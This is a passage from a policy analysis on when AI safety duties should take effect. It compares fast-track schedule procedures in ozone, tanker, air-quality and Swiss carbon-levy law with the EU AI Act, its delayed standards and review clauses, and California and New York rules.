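Even an unreliable trigger protects about as well as moving the date forward by a year, and firms go longer without the duty if the capability is slow to arrive. Bringing the backstop forward by a year helps slightly more than cutting the miss rate from 30% to 10%. This is useful because legislatures control the date but not the quality of the test. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which would start some duties too soon.

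The law must also specify whose model counts. If each developer's duty depends on its own model, a company gets no warning until that model meets the trigger. If the first model to meet the trigger starts the duty for all frontier developers, the others get extra time to prepare, equal to their lag behind the leader. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the extra time is modest, but it could cover much of a six-month compliance period. The leader gets no extra time, so the law would need to set its trigger further below the dangerous level of capability or shorten its compliance period.

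## Letting a schedule move forward after it becomes law

A trigger helps only if the drafter chose the right condition in advance. Officials may learn a year or two after a law passes that its whole schedule is too slow. Amending the law can take as long as passing it did, so some laws and treaties include a faster procedure for bringing dates forward or imposing stricter duties.

Four of these procedures have records long enough to judge. They come from a treaty on the ozone layer, the international rules on oil tankers, American air-quality law and a Swiss tax on heating fuel. A drafter will want to know about each who determines that the schedule is too slow, who decides to change it, how soon the change binds, who can opt out, and what the results were.

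### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chemicals that destroy the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most ultraviolet light. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its modest first schedule required industrial countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998.

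The treaty also required its parties to reassess these limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. Based on the panels' findings, the parties could change the size and timing of the cuts through an *adjustment*. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide as a last resort. In 1987, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption.

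An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, unless they choose another date, under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

Scientists soon found that the 1987 schedule was too slow. In March 1988 an expert panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000. Another assessment, in late 1991, found losses in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties moved the end date to 1996.

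| Agreed at | Limits on CFC consumption in industrial countries | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 50% cut from mid-1998 | 1 January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, none from 2000 | 7 March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, none from 1996 | 22 September 1993 |

The dates in the last column come partly from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The wait is longer than the six-month rule suggests, because the six months begin only when the UN sends its notice. The London change took more than eight months to become binding, and the Copenhagen change took almost ten. A later set of adjustments took eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

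The short procedure works only for chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In London they agreed on both the adjustment and an amendment that added chemicals such as the solvent methyl chloroform. The amendment took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment.

In 2007 the parties used the same procedure for HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. Several governments proposed changes in March, the parties agreed in September, and the new limits became binding in May 2008. For developing countries, the freeze on HCFCs moved from 2016 to 2013 and the near-complete phase-out from 2040 to 2030. For industrial countries, the cut due in 2010 rose from 65% to 75%.

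A government that dislikes an adjustment can escape it only by leaving the treaty, which takes a year's notice. The treaty did give developing countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, 14 years longer than industrial countries, and it let the parties exempt essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Most industrial countries met their 1996 deadline, but Russia and several of its neighbours missed it, and smugglers supplied some of the remaining demand.

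### Single-hull oil tankers

In 1992 the parties to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, required double hulls on new tankers and set a slow schedule for retiring existing single-hull tankers, which have only one layer of steel between their cargo and the sea. No expert panel was responsible for judging whether the schedule was fast enough, so the parties changed it only after shipwrecks.

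In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, brought forward its meeting to vote on a response, according to the trade site Marine Link. At that meeting, in April 2001, IMO members set 2015 as the main cut-off date for single-hull tankers.

In November 2002 the *Prestige* sank off north-west Spain and spilled about three times as much. A year later the IMO brought its final dates forward again, from 2007 to 2005 for the oldest large tankers and from 2015 to 2010 for most others (Marine Link, *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out*, 2003).

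These changes became binding through *tacit acceptance*, which treats silence as consent. An amendment takes effect unless objections come from at least a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. This avoids a long wait for ratifications, but the treaty still allows at least ten months for objections and another six before the change applies. Both tanker amendments took exactly that minimum of 16 months. The IMO described September 2002 as the earliest possible date for the first, according to the environmental news site edie. Meade (2003), written a week after the second was adopted, already gave its effective date as 5 April 2005.

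The EU moved much faster after the *Prestige*. The Commission proposed stricter rules on 20 December 2002, and the Parliament and Council adopted them the following July. Marine Link's *Single-hull Tankers Banned from October 21* reports that they took effect in October 2003. According to Marine Link, the IMO's secretary-general complained that the EU should have used a fast-track procedure the IMO had already agreed to. His complaint had some merit, since a regional ban can send old ships to other regions' ports. But the EU's rules took effect more than 17 months before the IMO's equivalent, which the IMO adopted only six weeks after the EU's took effect.

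A state can refuse an IMO amendment by objecting in time. The rules also let countries keep some newer single-hull tankers on their registers in service after 2010 if the ships passed an inspection, though other countries could turn them away from their ports. The oldest tankers, those built before April 1982, had no such exception and had to stop trading on the day the new schedule took effect, as FreightWaves' *IMO ban of old single hull tankers implemented* (2005) reported.

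### Missed ozone deadlines in the United States

The US Clean Air Act limits ground-level ozone, which damages people's lungs. It sorts areas that exceed the limit into five classes, from marginal to extreme. A marginal area has three years to comply, and an extreme area has twenty.

An area that misses its deadline moves up at least one class, which gives it more time but stricter duties. In a moderate area, for example, a plant that can emit 100 tons of ozone-forming pollution a year counts as a major source and faces the toughest permit rules. The threshold drops to 50 tons in a serious area, 25 in a severe one and 10 in an extreme one.

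Air monitors show whether an area has met the limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then has six months to publish its finding, according to a lawsuit from Earthjustice (2022). If the area failed, the statute itself requires the stricter class, so EPA has little say over the result beyond controlling its timing.

| Limit and class | Areas' deadline | EPA's finding due | EPA's finding published | Months late |
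|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 limit, marginal | July 2015 | January 2016 | May 2016 | 3.5 |
| 2008 limit, moderate | July 2018 | January 2019 | August 2019 | 7 |
| 2008 limit, serious | July 2021 | January 2022 | October 2022 | 8.5 |
| 2015 limit, marginal | August 2021 | February 2022 | October 2022 | 8 |

EPA was late in all four of these national rounds, by nearly seven months on average. Environmental groups sued over several of the delays. Earthjustice's *Advocates Challenge EPA for Leaving Weak Clean Air Protections in Place* calls a 2019 case concerning eight states a straightforward deadline suit. In April 2025 the Center for Biological Diversity filed another suit over areas under the 2015 limit (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025).

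A lawsuit can make an agency act quickly. In September 2023 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued EPA for failing to declare that states had not submitted required plans. Nineteen days later, EPA issued findings against 11 states, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. But the states then had 18 months to submit complete plans before mandatory sanctions began.

Areas have several ways to avoid moving up a category. EPA can give an area that narrowly missed its deadline up to two one-year extensions. A state can ask EPA to disregard days with wildfire smoke, or show that the area would have complied without pollution from abroad. Still, areas do eventually move up. Under the 2008 limit, Houston and Dallas moved from moderate to serious in 2019 and from serious to severe in 2022.

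EPA is reconsidering what happens to an area's unfinished duties when the area moves to a stricter class, according to its page *Ozone Implementation Regulatory Actions*. It published a proposal in June 2026, and NRDC (2026) and seven other groups say the proposal is contrary to the statute. If areas could drop overdue work when they moved, they would partly benefit from missing a deadline.

### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

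Switzerland taxes heating oil, natural gas and other fossil fuels burned for heat. The *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* set the rate at 36 francs per tonne of CO2 and allowed the government to raise it to 120 if emissions missed interim targets. The government then wrote the steps for raising the rate into the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions*.

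| Date of possible increase | Year of emissions that counts | Rate if emissions exceed this share of the 1990 level | Rate that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 2012 | 60 francs above 79% | 60 francs |
| January 2016 | 2014 | 72 francs above 76%, 84 francs above 78% | 84 francs |
| January 2018 | 2016 | 96 francs above 73%, 120 francs above 76% | 96 francs |
| January 2022 | 2020 | 120 francs above 67% | 120 francs |

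The environment office publishes the emissions figures each July. If the figure is above the threshold, the new rate automatically starts the following January. In 2016 and 2018, the size of any increase depended on how far emissions exceeded the threshold, so a small error in the data could change the rate by only one step. The office also adjusts the figures for temperature and sunshine before comparing them with the thresholds, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO₂ statistics* (2026). Without that correction, a mild winter could have cancelled an increase.

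The 2022 increase was the hardest political test. The broadcaster Swissinfo reported that emissions in 2020 were 31% below the 1990 level, short of the required 33%. In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a new climate law in a referendum. The levy still rose from 96 to 120 francs the following January, according to the research firm Enerdata, because the increase depended only on the existing rules.

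Firms that commit to cutting their emissions can avoid the levy, and large emitters in the emissions trading system are also exempt, according to the Federal Office for the Environment. Both groups still have another climate duty. The mechanism's main weakness is that the levy reached its 120-franc maximum in 2022, and current law provides for no further increases, however high emissions are.

### How long the changes took

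The table shows the time from the first public sign that the schedule was too slow to the date the stricter rules became law. The starting points are different kinds of events, so differences of a month or two mean little.

| Change | Sign | Decision | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, London | Ozone report, March 1988 | June 1990 | March 1991 | 36 months |
| CFCs, Copenhagen | New assessment, October 1991 | November 1992 | September 1993 | 23 months |
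| HCFCs | Governments' proposals, March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 | 14 months |
| Tankers, IMO after *Erika* | Spill, December 1999 | April 2001 | September 2002 | 33 months |
| Tankers, IMO after *Prestige* | Spill, November 2002 | December 2003 | April 2005 | 29 months |
| Tankers, EU after *Prestige* | Spill, November 2002 | July 2003 | October 2003 | 11 months |
| US ozone, 2015 limit | Missed deadline, August 2021 | October 2022 | November 2022 | 15 months |
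| Swiss levy | End of the measured year, December 2020 | Fixed in advance | January 2022 | 12 months |

The EU's ordinary legislation was faster than every special procedure here, but it had strong public anger behind it, and governments had already debated the same measures after the *Erika*. A drafter cannot count on either condition. The Swiss levy was nearly as fast without any crisis.

The delays came at different stages. For the London adjustment, 27 of the 36 months passed before the parties decided, and for the US ozone areas, 14 of the 15 months passed before the decision. A shorter notice period would have helped little in either case. For the IMO's rules, 16 months passed after each decision, so a shorter notice period would have helped a great deal.

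Suppose an AI duty is due to start at month 30, and officials learn at month 6 that progress has sped up. A dangerous capability has not yet arrived, but the median wait for it is now 12 more months. If the monthly chance of arrival is constant, the expected uncovered period, when the capability exists but the duty is not yet in force, is 11.0 months if officials leave the date alone. A procedure as quick as the Swiss one would start the duty at month 18 and cut this period to 3.3 months. One as quick as the US ozone rules would cut it to 5.0 months. The Copenhagen procedure would finish at month 29 and cut it only to 10.3 months. The London procedure would finish a year after the duty's original start date.

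### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The CFC phase-out sped up partly because chemical companies were developing substitutes by 1990. Shipyards, likewise, already built the double-hulled tankers that would replace single-hulled ones. The equivalent for AI is a known way to comply with a duty. Developers already write risk assessments, report some incidents and admit some outside evaluators, so a regulator could bring those duties forward by many months. But nobody yet knows how to keep a much stronger model under a strict ceiling on catastrophic risk. Bringing that duty forward would amount to ordering developers to stop building such models, which may be justified but is a different decision. The ozone case is also an argument against waiting until every substitute is ready, because the first CFC limits gave companies a reason to develop them.

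Some producers also stood to gain. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and Marine Link expected owners of modern tankers to earn higher freight rates once older ships left the market. Comparable incentives in AI are weaker. Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to admit the outside evaluators that it already accepts. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wants has been EU law since August 2025. But no developer sells more models because a safety duty starts early. The clearest winners would be auditors and testing firms, which have far less political influence than DuPont had.

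The treaty's parties could measure ozone, the Swiss could count tonnes of CO2, and anyone can tell a single hull from a double one. But measures of AI capability conflict, as they did over the apparent break in early 2026, so a decision to speed up would be easier to dispute. Officials could correct for known distortions, as the Swiss did, for example by adjusting pretraining loss for how each company splits text into tokens. The tanker rules used no measure of danger because the spills were evidence enough. AI policy may well end up responding to disasters in the same way by default, which is the worst of these models for irreversible harms.

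AI has one clear advantage because only a handful of companies build the frontier models, so a regulator can notify all of them in a day. But the regulator needs staff to find out whether the schedule is too slow. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. The Montreal Protocol's parties could draw on expert panels with a duty to report. The AI Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a particular model but cannot change a date.

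### What AI law allows

The AI Act lets the European Commission change parts of the law through *delegated acts*, which do not need a new vote of approval. The most important of these powers for frontier models is in *Article 51* (European Commission page), under which the Commission "shall" amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, and add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can also update the criteria for designating a model that falls below the threshold. The legislators' reason, given in *Recital 173* (Mishcon de Reya page), is to let the framework adapt where necessary.

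The procedure is fairly quick. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Under *Chapter XI* of the amended Act, either can block it within three months or extend that period by another three. A delegated act adopted on 1 March 2027 could take effect in June, or in September if either extended the period. Designating a single model is quicker still, because the Commission decides it without such an objection period.

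Most of the political pressure on the threshold so far has been to loosen it. France and Germany pushed for a higher number to spare local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April it still had not committed to a change, though tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

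The Commission can also add high-risk uses, but only in areas the Act already lists and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing high-risk uses. The Omnibus seems to have delayed this power along with the high-risk duties. It postponed the whole section of the Act that contains the power, and *Article 7*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives December 2027 as the earliest date the article applies.

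The Commission can quickly bring more models under the existing duties, but none of these powers covers the application dates, so it needs new legislation to start a duty sooner. The Montreal Protocol works in almost the opposite way. Its parties can quickly change the dates for a listed chemical but need an amendment to add another chemical.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a way to start the high-risk duties early. Duties for uses such as hiring would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and duties for AI inside regulated products would start twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, the first set would start by December 2027 and the second by August 2028.

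If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 January 2027, the hiring rules would have started in July, five months before the end date. The Commission noted that a confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not affect when those rules started, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The start date depended on whether firms could comply, not on the level of danger, so a leap in capability would not have moved it.

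Parliament's committees rejected the idea in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and asked for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes fixed dates. Its preamble says the Commission should have its support measures ready in time, but the duties won't start sooner if those measures are ready early.

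California gives its officials less power. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and the legislature decides. An ordinary California law takes effect the January after it passes. One with an urgency clause takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. A drafter would need to check the amended statute for limits on the office's power to make rules.

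### Legal certainty and delegated power

Firms complain that a movable date makes planning difficult, because they may have to hire staff, redesign products and sign contracts long before a duty starts. The European Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, as SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports. Ireland called fixed timelines essential in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected.

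The Commission replied that its end dates gave firms predictability, since they always knew the latest possible start. But a firm that has to be ready early worries about the earliest date, so a guaranteed notice period protects it better. The plan included one of at least six months. The Swiss ordinance protected fuel buyers better still, because they knew more than a year ahead what each level of emissions would mean for the tax. A fixed date can also change. The EU dropped its August 2026 deadline six days beforehand, so the fixed schedule mainly hurt the firms that had prepared on time.

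Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act makes uncertainty part of the law by treating systemic risk as a flexible category with no clear boundary. If officials could also move the schedule, developers would be unsure when the duties start as well as whether they are covered. Letting officials change either the dates or the scope, but not both at once, would address this. Parties to the Montreal Protocol accept majority votes on dates partly because they have already agreed which chemicals those votes can affect.

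Delegation also raises the question of who should decide when a duty starts. EU law lets the Commission change only non-essential elements of an act, and the start of a major duty is arguably essential. The Commission argued that this limit did not apply because its confirmation would not amend or supplement the Act, as the legislators would already have fixed the consequence. On that theory, Parliament and the Council would have lost the veto they hold over delegated acts, so their resistance was reasonable on this point.

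A legislature can keep that veto without delaying the duty much. Suppose a regulator may bring a duty forward after an expert panel publishes a finding that the schedule is too slow. The legislature has three months to object, and firms get six months' notice. The duty starts nine months after the regulator's decision if one period follows the other, or six months after it if both begin on the same day. Starting both together means some firms will begin preparing for a date that the legislature then cancels.

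A regulator under pressure could use the same power to postpone. The Commission can already loosen requirements as well as tighten them, since it can raise the compute threshold and, once Article 7 applies, remove uses from the high-risk list. The drafter can limit the short procedure to earlier dates and stricter thresholds and leave any loosening to ordinary legislation, though this makes a mistaken acceleration slower to correct. Requiring incident reports or outside evaluators too early causes some months of unnecessary work. Wrongly bringing forward a rule that stops a model's release does much more harm, so the regulator's decision to do so should lapse after a few months unless the legislature confirms it.

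## Reviews and official deadlines that are missed

Moving a date forward helps only if officials are ready. Before a firm can obey a testing duty, somebody has to write the test and license the people who run it. Later, somebody has to check whether the duty still fits the technology. Laws set deadlines for this work too, but officials often miss them without consequence.

### The European standards

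The clearest case of missed deadlines in AI law is the harmonised standards for the EU's high-risk duties. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard recognised in EU law, and authorities presume that a firm following it complies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and also missed a new one of August 2025, which the Commission had set in June 2025.

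The first standard arrived in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system that providers of AI systems must run. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. By then, firms had waited 41 months for one standard, and the rest were still under development.

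The original timetable was not reckless. It left 16 months between the standards' first deadline and the start of the high-risk duties in August 2026. If S is the month in which the standards are due, L the month in which the duty starts and c the number of months firms need to comply, then

slack = L − S − c.

If firms need 12 months to prepare, the plan had room for a four-month delay, but the first standard took effect 18 months late. To give firms the same 12 months before the new start date of December 2027, the remaining standards would have to be in force by December 2026.

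Standards are also slow outside AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, depends on standards too. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), the Commission was preparing in July 2026 to postpone some of the law's standards deadlines by two months, and the Official Journal had not yet listed any of the standards.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for giving firms guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports. Several member states had not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules.

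Late guidance does not have to delay a duty. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties it explains. Those duties still started on time in August. The Commission could not fine providers for another year, so they had time to work out what the code meant. The high-risk duties had no such grace period, and they applied to far more firms, many with little experience of this kind of regulation.

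### A duty that waits for its standards

In November 2025 the Commission responded by proposing the conditional start described earlier. The high-risk duties would start after the Commission confirmed that firms had what they needed to comply, or on the backstop dates. Under the proposal, which the European Parliament printed beside its own amendments, the Commission could base its confirmation on common specifications or its own guidelines as well as on harmonised standards. This means the Commission would have been judging whether its own work was finished.

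The European Parliament and Council had to judge this plan without a separate impact assessment, because the Commission considered its amendments technical. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the duties tied to standards and official guidance, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional start and turned the Commission's backstop dates into the start dates. The final preamble lists legal certainty and avoiding further delays as aims.

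With one standard in force by October 2026, the conditional start would probably have made little difference. But a drafter considering a similar provision should consider who benefits when a standard is late. Companies supply many of the experts on standards committees, and if a duty doesn't apply until its standard is ready, each month of delay gives those companies another month before they have to comply. Even if nobody obstructs the work, a standard can be late because no one with influence is in a hurry.

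A simple example shows how waiting can add risk. Suppose a test is due at month 18 and the duty that uses it starts at month 24. The test has a 50% chance of being on time, 30% of being a year late and 20% of being two years late. As before, the dangerous capability has a constant monthly chance of arriving, with a median arrival time of 24 months.

| Rule | Average start of the duty | Expected uncovered period |
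|---|---|---|
| Duty waits for the test, however late | Month 32.4 | 11.8 months |
| Duty waits, but no later than month 36 | Month 30 | 10.2 months |
| Duty starts at month 24, with a fallback test if necessary | Month 24 | 6.7 months |

The last row assumes that the fallback protects people as well as the finished test would. If the fallback were only half as effective until the finished test was in use, the equivalent figure would be 9.3 months, which is still better than waiting with a backstop. The example also assumes that the chance of delay is the same under all three rules, which makes the two that reward delay look better than they should.

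Fixed dates have a different weakness, because legislators can move them. The AI Act's original date of 2 August 2026 remained law until the Omnibus passed, and Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* describes intense pressure to finish before that date. Under that pressure, legislators decided to postpone the date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, but someone who wants to keep them can make the same complaint, since a later date does not produce a standard.

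The European Union set new deadlines for the Commission in the Omnibus, and some leave firms much more time than others.

| The Commission's task | Due | Start of the duty it supports | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale | 2 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 3 months |
| Guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety law | 1 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
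| Rules removing duplicate requirements for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Requirements for AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | None guaranteed |

Denmark wanted guidance at least six months before the duties begin, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Parliament had proposed February 2027 for the monitoring guidance, which would have left ten months instead of three. The last row is the most worrying because the Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's own high-risk regime, so AI in machinery would have no equivalent requirements if the Commission is late. The preamble gives no date for the standards themselves.

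### Fallbacks for missing standards and testers

The AI Act already contained a substitute for late standards. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called *common specifications*, and a firm that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission may do this if it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. There must also be no suitable standard published in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable period.

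The standards bodies had clearly missed their deadline by September 2025. But the article says only that the Commission "may" issue common specifications, and the phrase "a reasonable period" gives a reluctant Commission an excuse to keep waiting. The Omnibus's preamble lists common specifications among the things that were late. A stronger clause would require the Commission to publish a common specification within, say, six months of a missed deadline, and to withdraw it once the standard is ready.

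This fallback isn't available yet for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any standards for them, and without a request it cannot meet Article 41's conditions. It points providers instead to the code of practice, which they can use to show how they comply, but which does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Relying on the code may be sensible for frontier models for now, because experts can revise it in months, while a standard that took 41 months would describe testing methods for a much earlier generation of models.

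Testers can be late as well. Some regulated products need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has approved to check them. The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under certain product laws check the AI in those products too, if the earlier approval covered specified points about their competence and independence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This is a good stopgap because it uses people who already know how to inspect medical devices or lifts, but it is less well drafted. Under the preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, which would end it half a year before the duties start, while the article sets only a deadline for applying.

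An older EU law shows the value of writing a fallback for missed deadlines into the statute. The 2012 biocides regulation, which covers products such as disinfectants and household pesticides, gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to define which chemicals disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. The Commission's criteria did not take effect until June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline. In the meantime, regulators applied cruder interim criteria that legislators had written into the regulation for this situation.

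### Review clauses

A *review clause* requires officials to re-examine a law by a set date. In *Review clauses in EU legislation*, a checklist for the European Parliament, Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke (2024) found such clauses in 178 of the 240 acts passed under the ordinary legislative procedure between January 2022 and September 2024. Of those, 150 required a review or evaluation, and the other 28 required only something lighter, such as a progress report.

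The effects of the clauses are harder to determine. The check-list shows parliamentary committees which reports the Commission owes them, but not whether the Commission delivered them. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) examined 133 reviews from four Commission departments between 2013 and 2016. The 49 full evaluations generally followed legal requirements and good practice, while the other 84 reviews did so less often. The auditors also found weaknesses in how reviews explained their methods and acknowledged the limits of their data. Parliament and the Council seldom responded directly to the reports they received.

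The auditors traced some of the trouble to how the laws were drafted. Of 34 recent laws, 32 had a review clause, but the clauses used terms with no agreed meaning, such as "review of all elements" or "report on the implementation and impact", so it was unclear what the Commission had to produce. Nine of the 34 did not require member states to collect data, which leaves a reviewer three years later with little evidence to assess.

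The law most similar to the AI Act is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires the Commission to report every four years. The Commission published the first report in June 2020, a month late, and the second in July 2024, two months late. These delays were short. In AI, the interval between reviews is a larger problem than late reports.

The AI Act's Article 112 sets several reviews:

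- every year, whether to change the list of prohibited practices or the list of high-risk uses;
- by August 2028, whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works;
- by August 2029, and every four years after that, an evaluation of the whole Act.

Two annual assessments should have been complete by December 2026, but there is little sign that they influenced the law. The Omnibus added bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Its preamble mentions the obligation to keep the prohibited practices under review when it explains these bans, but it cites no findings from an assessment. Cuatrecasas traces both bans to the Council and Parliament, since the Commission's proposal did not include them.

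The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties without postponing the reviews. Under the original dates, the August 2029 evaluation could have drawn on three years of experience with high-risk uses such as hiring. It can now draw on only 20 months, or 12 for AI inside regulated products. In its guidance, the Commission calls for at least three full years of data before an evaluation. Drafters who change a duty's start date should check every review date that was calculated from it.

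That three-year norm suits a question such as whether hiring rules have reduced discrimination, but it is too slow for checking whether a threshold still fits current models. If a change is equally likely to come at any time, the average delay before anyone is obliged to look at it is half the review interval, which is six months for a yearly review and two years for a four-yearly one. The law therefore needs separate clauses for the two questions, one requiring a short yearly check of capabilities and thresholds and the other a slower evaluation of whether the duties work. It can also require an extra check within, say, 60 days of a serious incident or a sudden jump in capability.

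California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's emergency services office and attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports by the same date. None of this was due by early December 2026, so compliance can't yet be judged. The obvious subject for the department's first assessment is the law's training compute threshold, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. But the law sets no automatic consequence if the department is late or the legislature ignores its advice.

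### California's electric cars

Frequent reviews can also weaken a schedule. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state from model year 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. At the time that meant selling battery-electric cars, and because nobody knew how fast batteries would improve, the board planned to review progress every two years.

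The reviews of 1992 and 1994 left the schedule alone. Then the board began to change it:

- In 1996 it dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002, after a panel of battery experts had concluded that better batteries would not be ready. In return, the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road.
- In 1998 it let very clean petrol cars count for up to six of the ten percentage points due in 2003.
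- In 2001 it reduced the share of fully zero-emission cars again, but added a higher target for later years.
- In 2003, after carmakers had won a court order against enforcement, it moved the start to 2005 and let them comply by building a small number of hydrogen cars.
- In 2008 it cut the number of fully zero-emission cars due between 2012 and 2014 from 25,000 to 7,500.

Each change reduced the number of zero-emission cars that companies had to supply in the next few years. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids together did not pass 10% of new sales in California until 2021, 18 years after the original date.

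The board had reasons for its decisions, since batteries in 1996 were expensive and heavy. The threat of the mandate also pushed companies to develop cleaner petrol engines and hybrids. The courts or the legislature might have overturned a schedule without reviews. The long process eventually led the board to tighten the rule substantially in 2012.

Still, the reviews were structurally biased toward relaxing the rule. They focused mostly on whether the industry was ready, and carmakers held much of the evidence about cost and technical progress. If a company invested early, the board could still relax the rule for rivals that had not. The board could also relax a requirement immediately, but had to give years of notice to tighten one. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's panels reported on damage to the ozone layer as well as on substitutes for the chemicals causing it, and their findings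 led governments to phase out those chemicals faster.

An AI review should therefore have to assess, in the same report, whether developers can comply and whether the danger has grown or come closer. Outside evaluators should supply part of the evidence on both questions. If the review finds that developers are not ready, the remedy should be a short extension for a named requirement, with a fixed end date, and a developer that asks for it should have to show what it has tried. The carmakers' 1996 agreement is also a useful precedent for an interim duty. A developer that gets more time for one safeguard can accept closer outside monitoring until the extension ends.

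### Sunset clauses

A law with a review clause continues unless someone changes it, whereas a *sunset clause* ends the law, or part of it, on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause forces legislators to pay attention and can win votes from people who would oppose a permanent law. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put an end date on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

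Safety duties that need periodic renewal can lapse because of a dispute unrelated to their merits. From 2007, the US government required chemical plants that terrorists might target to assess their weaknesses and protect themselves. Congress repeatedly renewed the programme for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme lapsed although nobody had concluded that the plants were safe. Federal inspectors lost the power to enforce security plans at the more than 3,000 plants it had covered.

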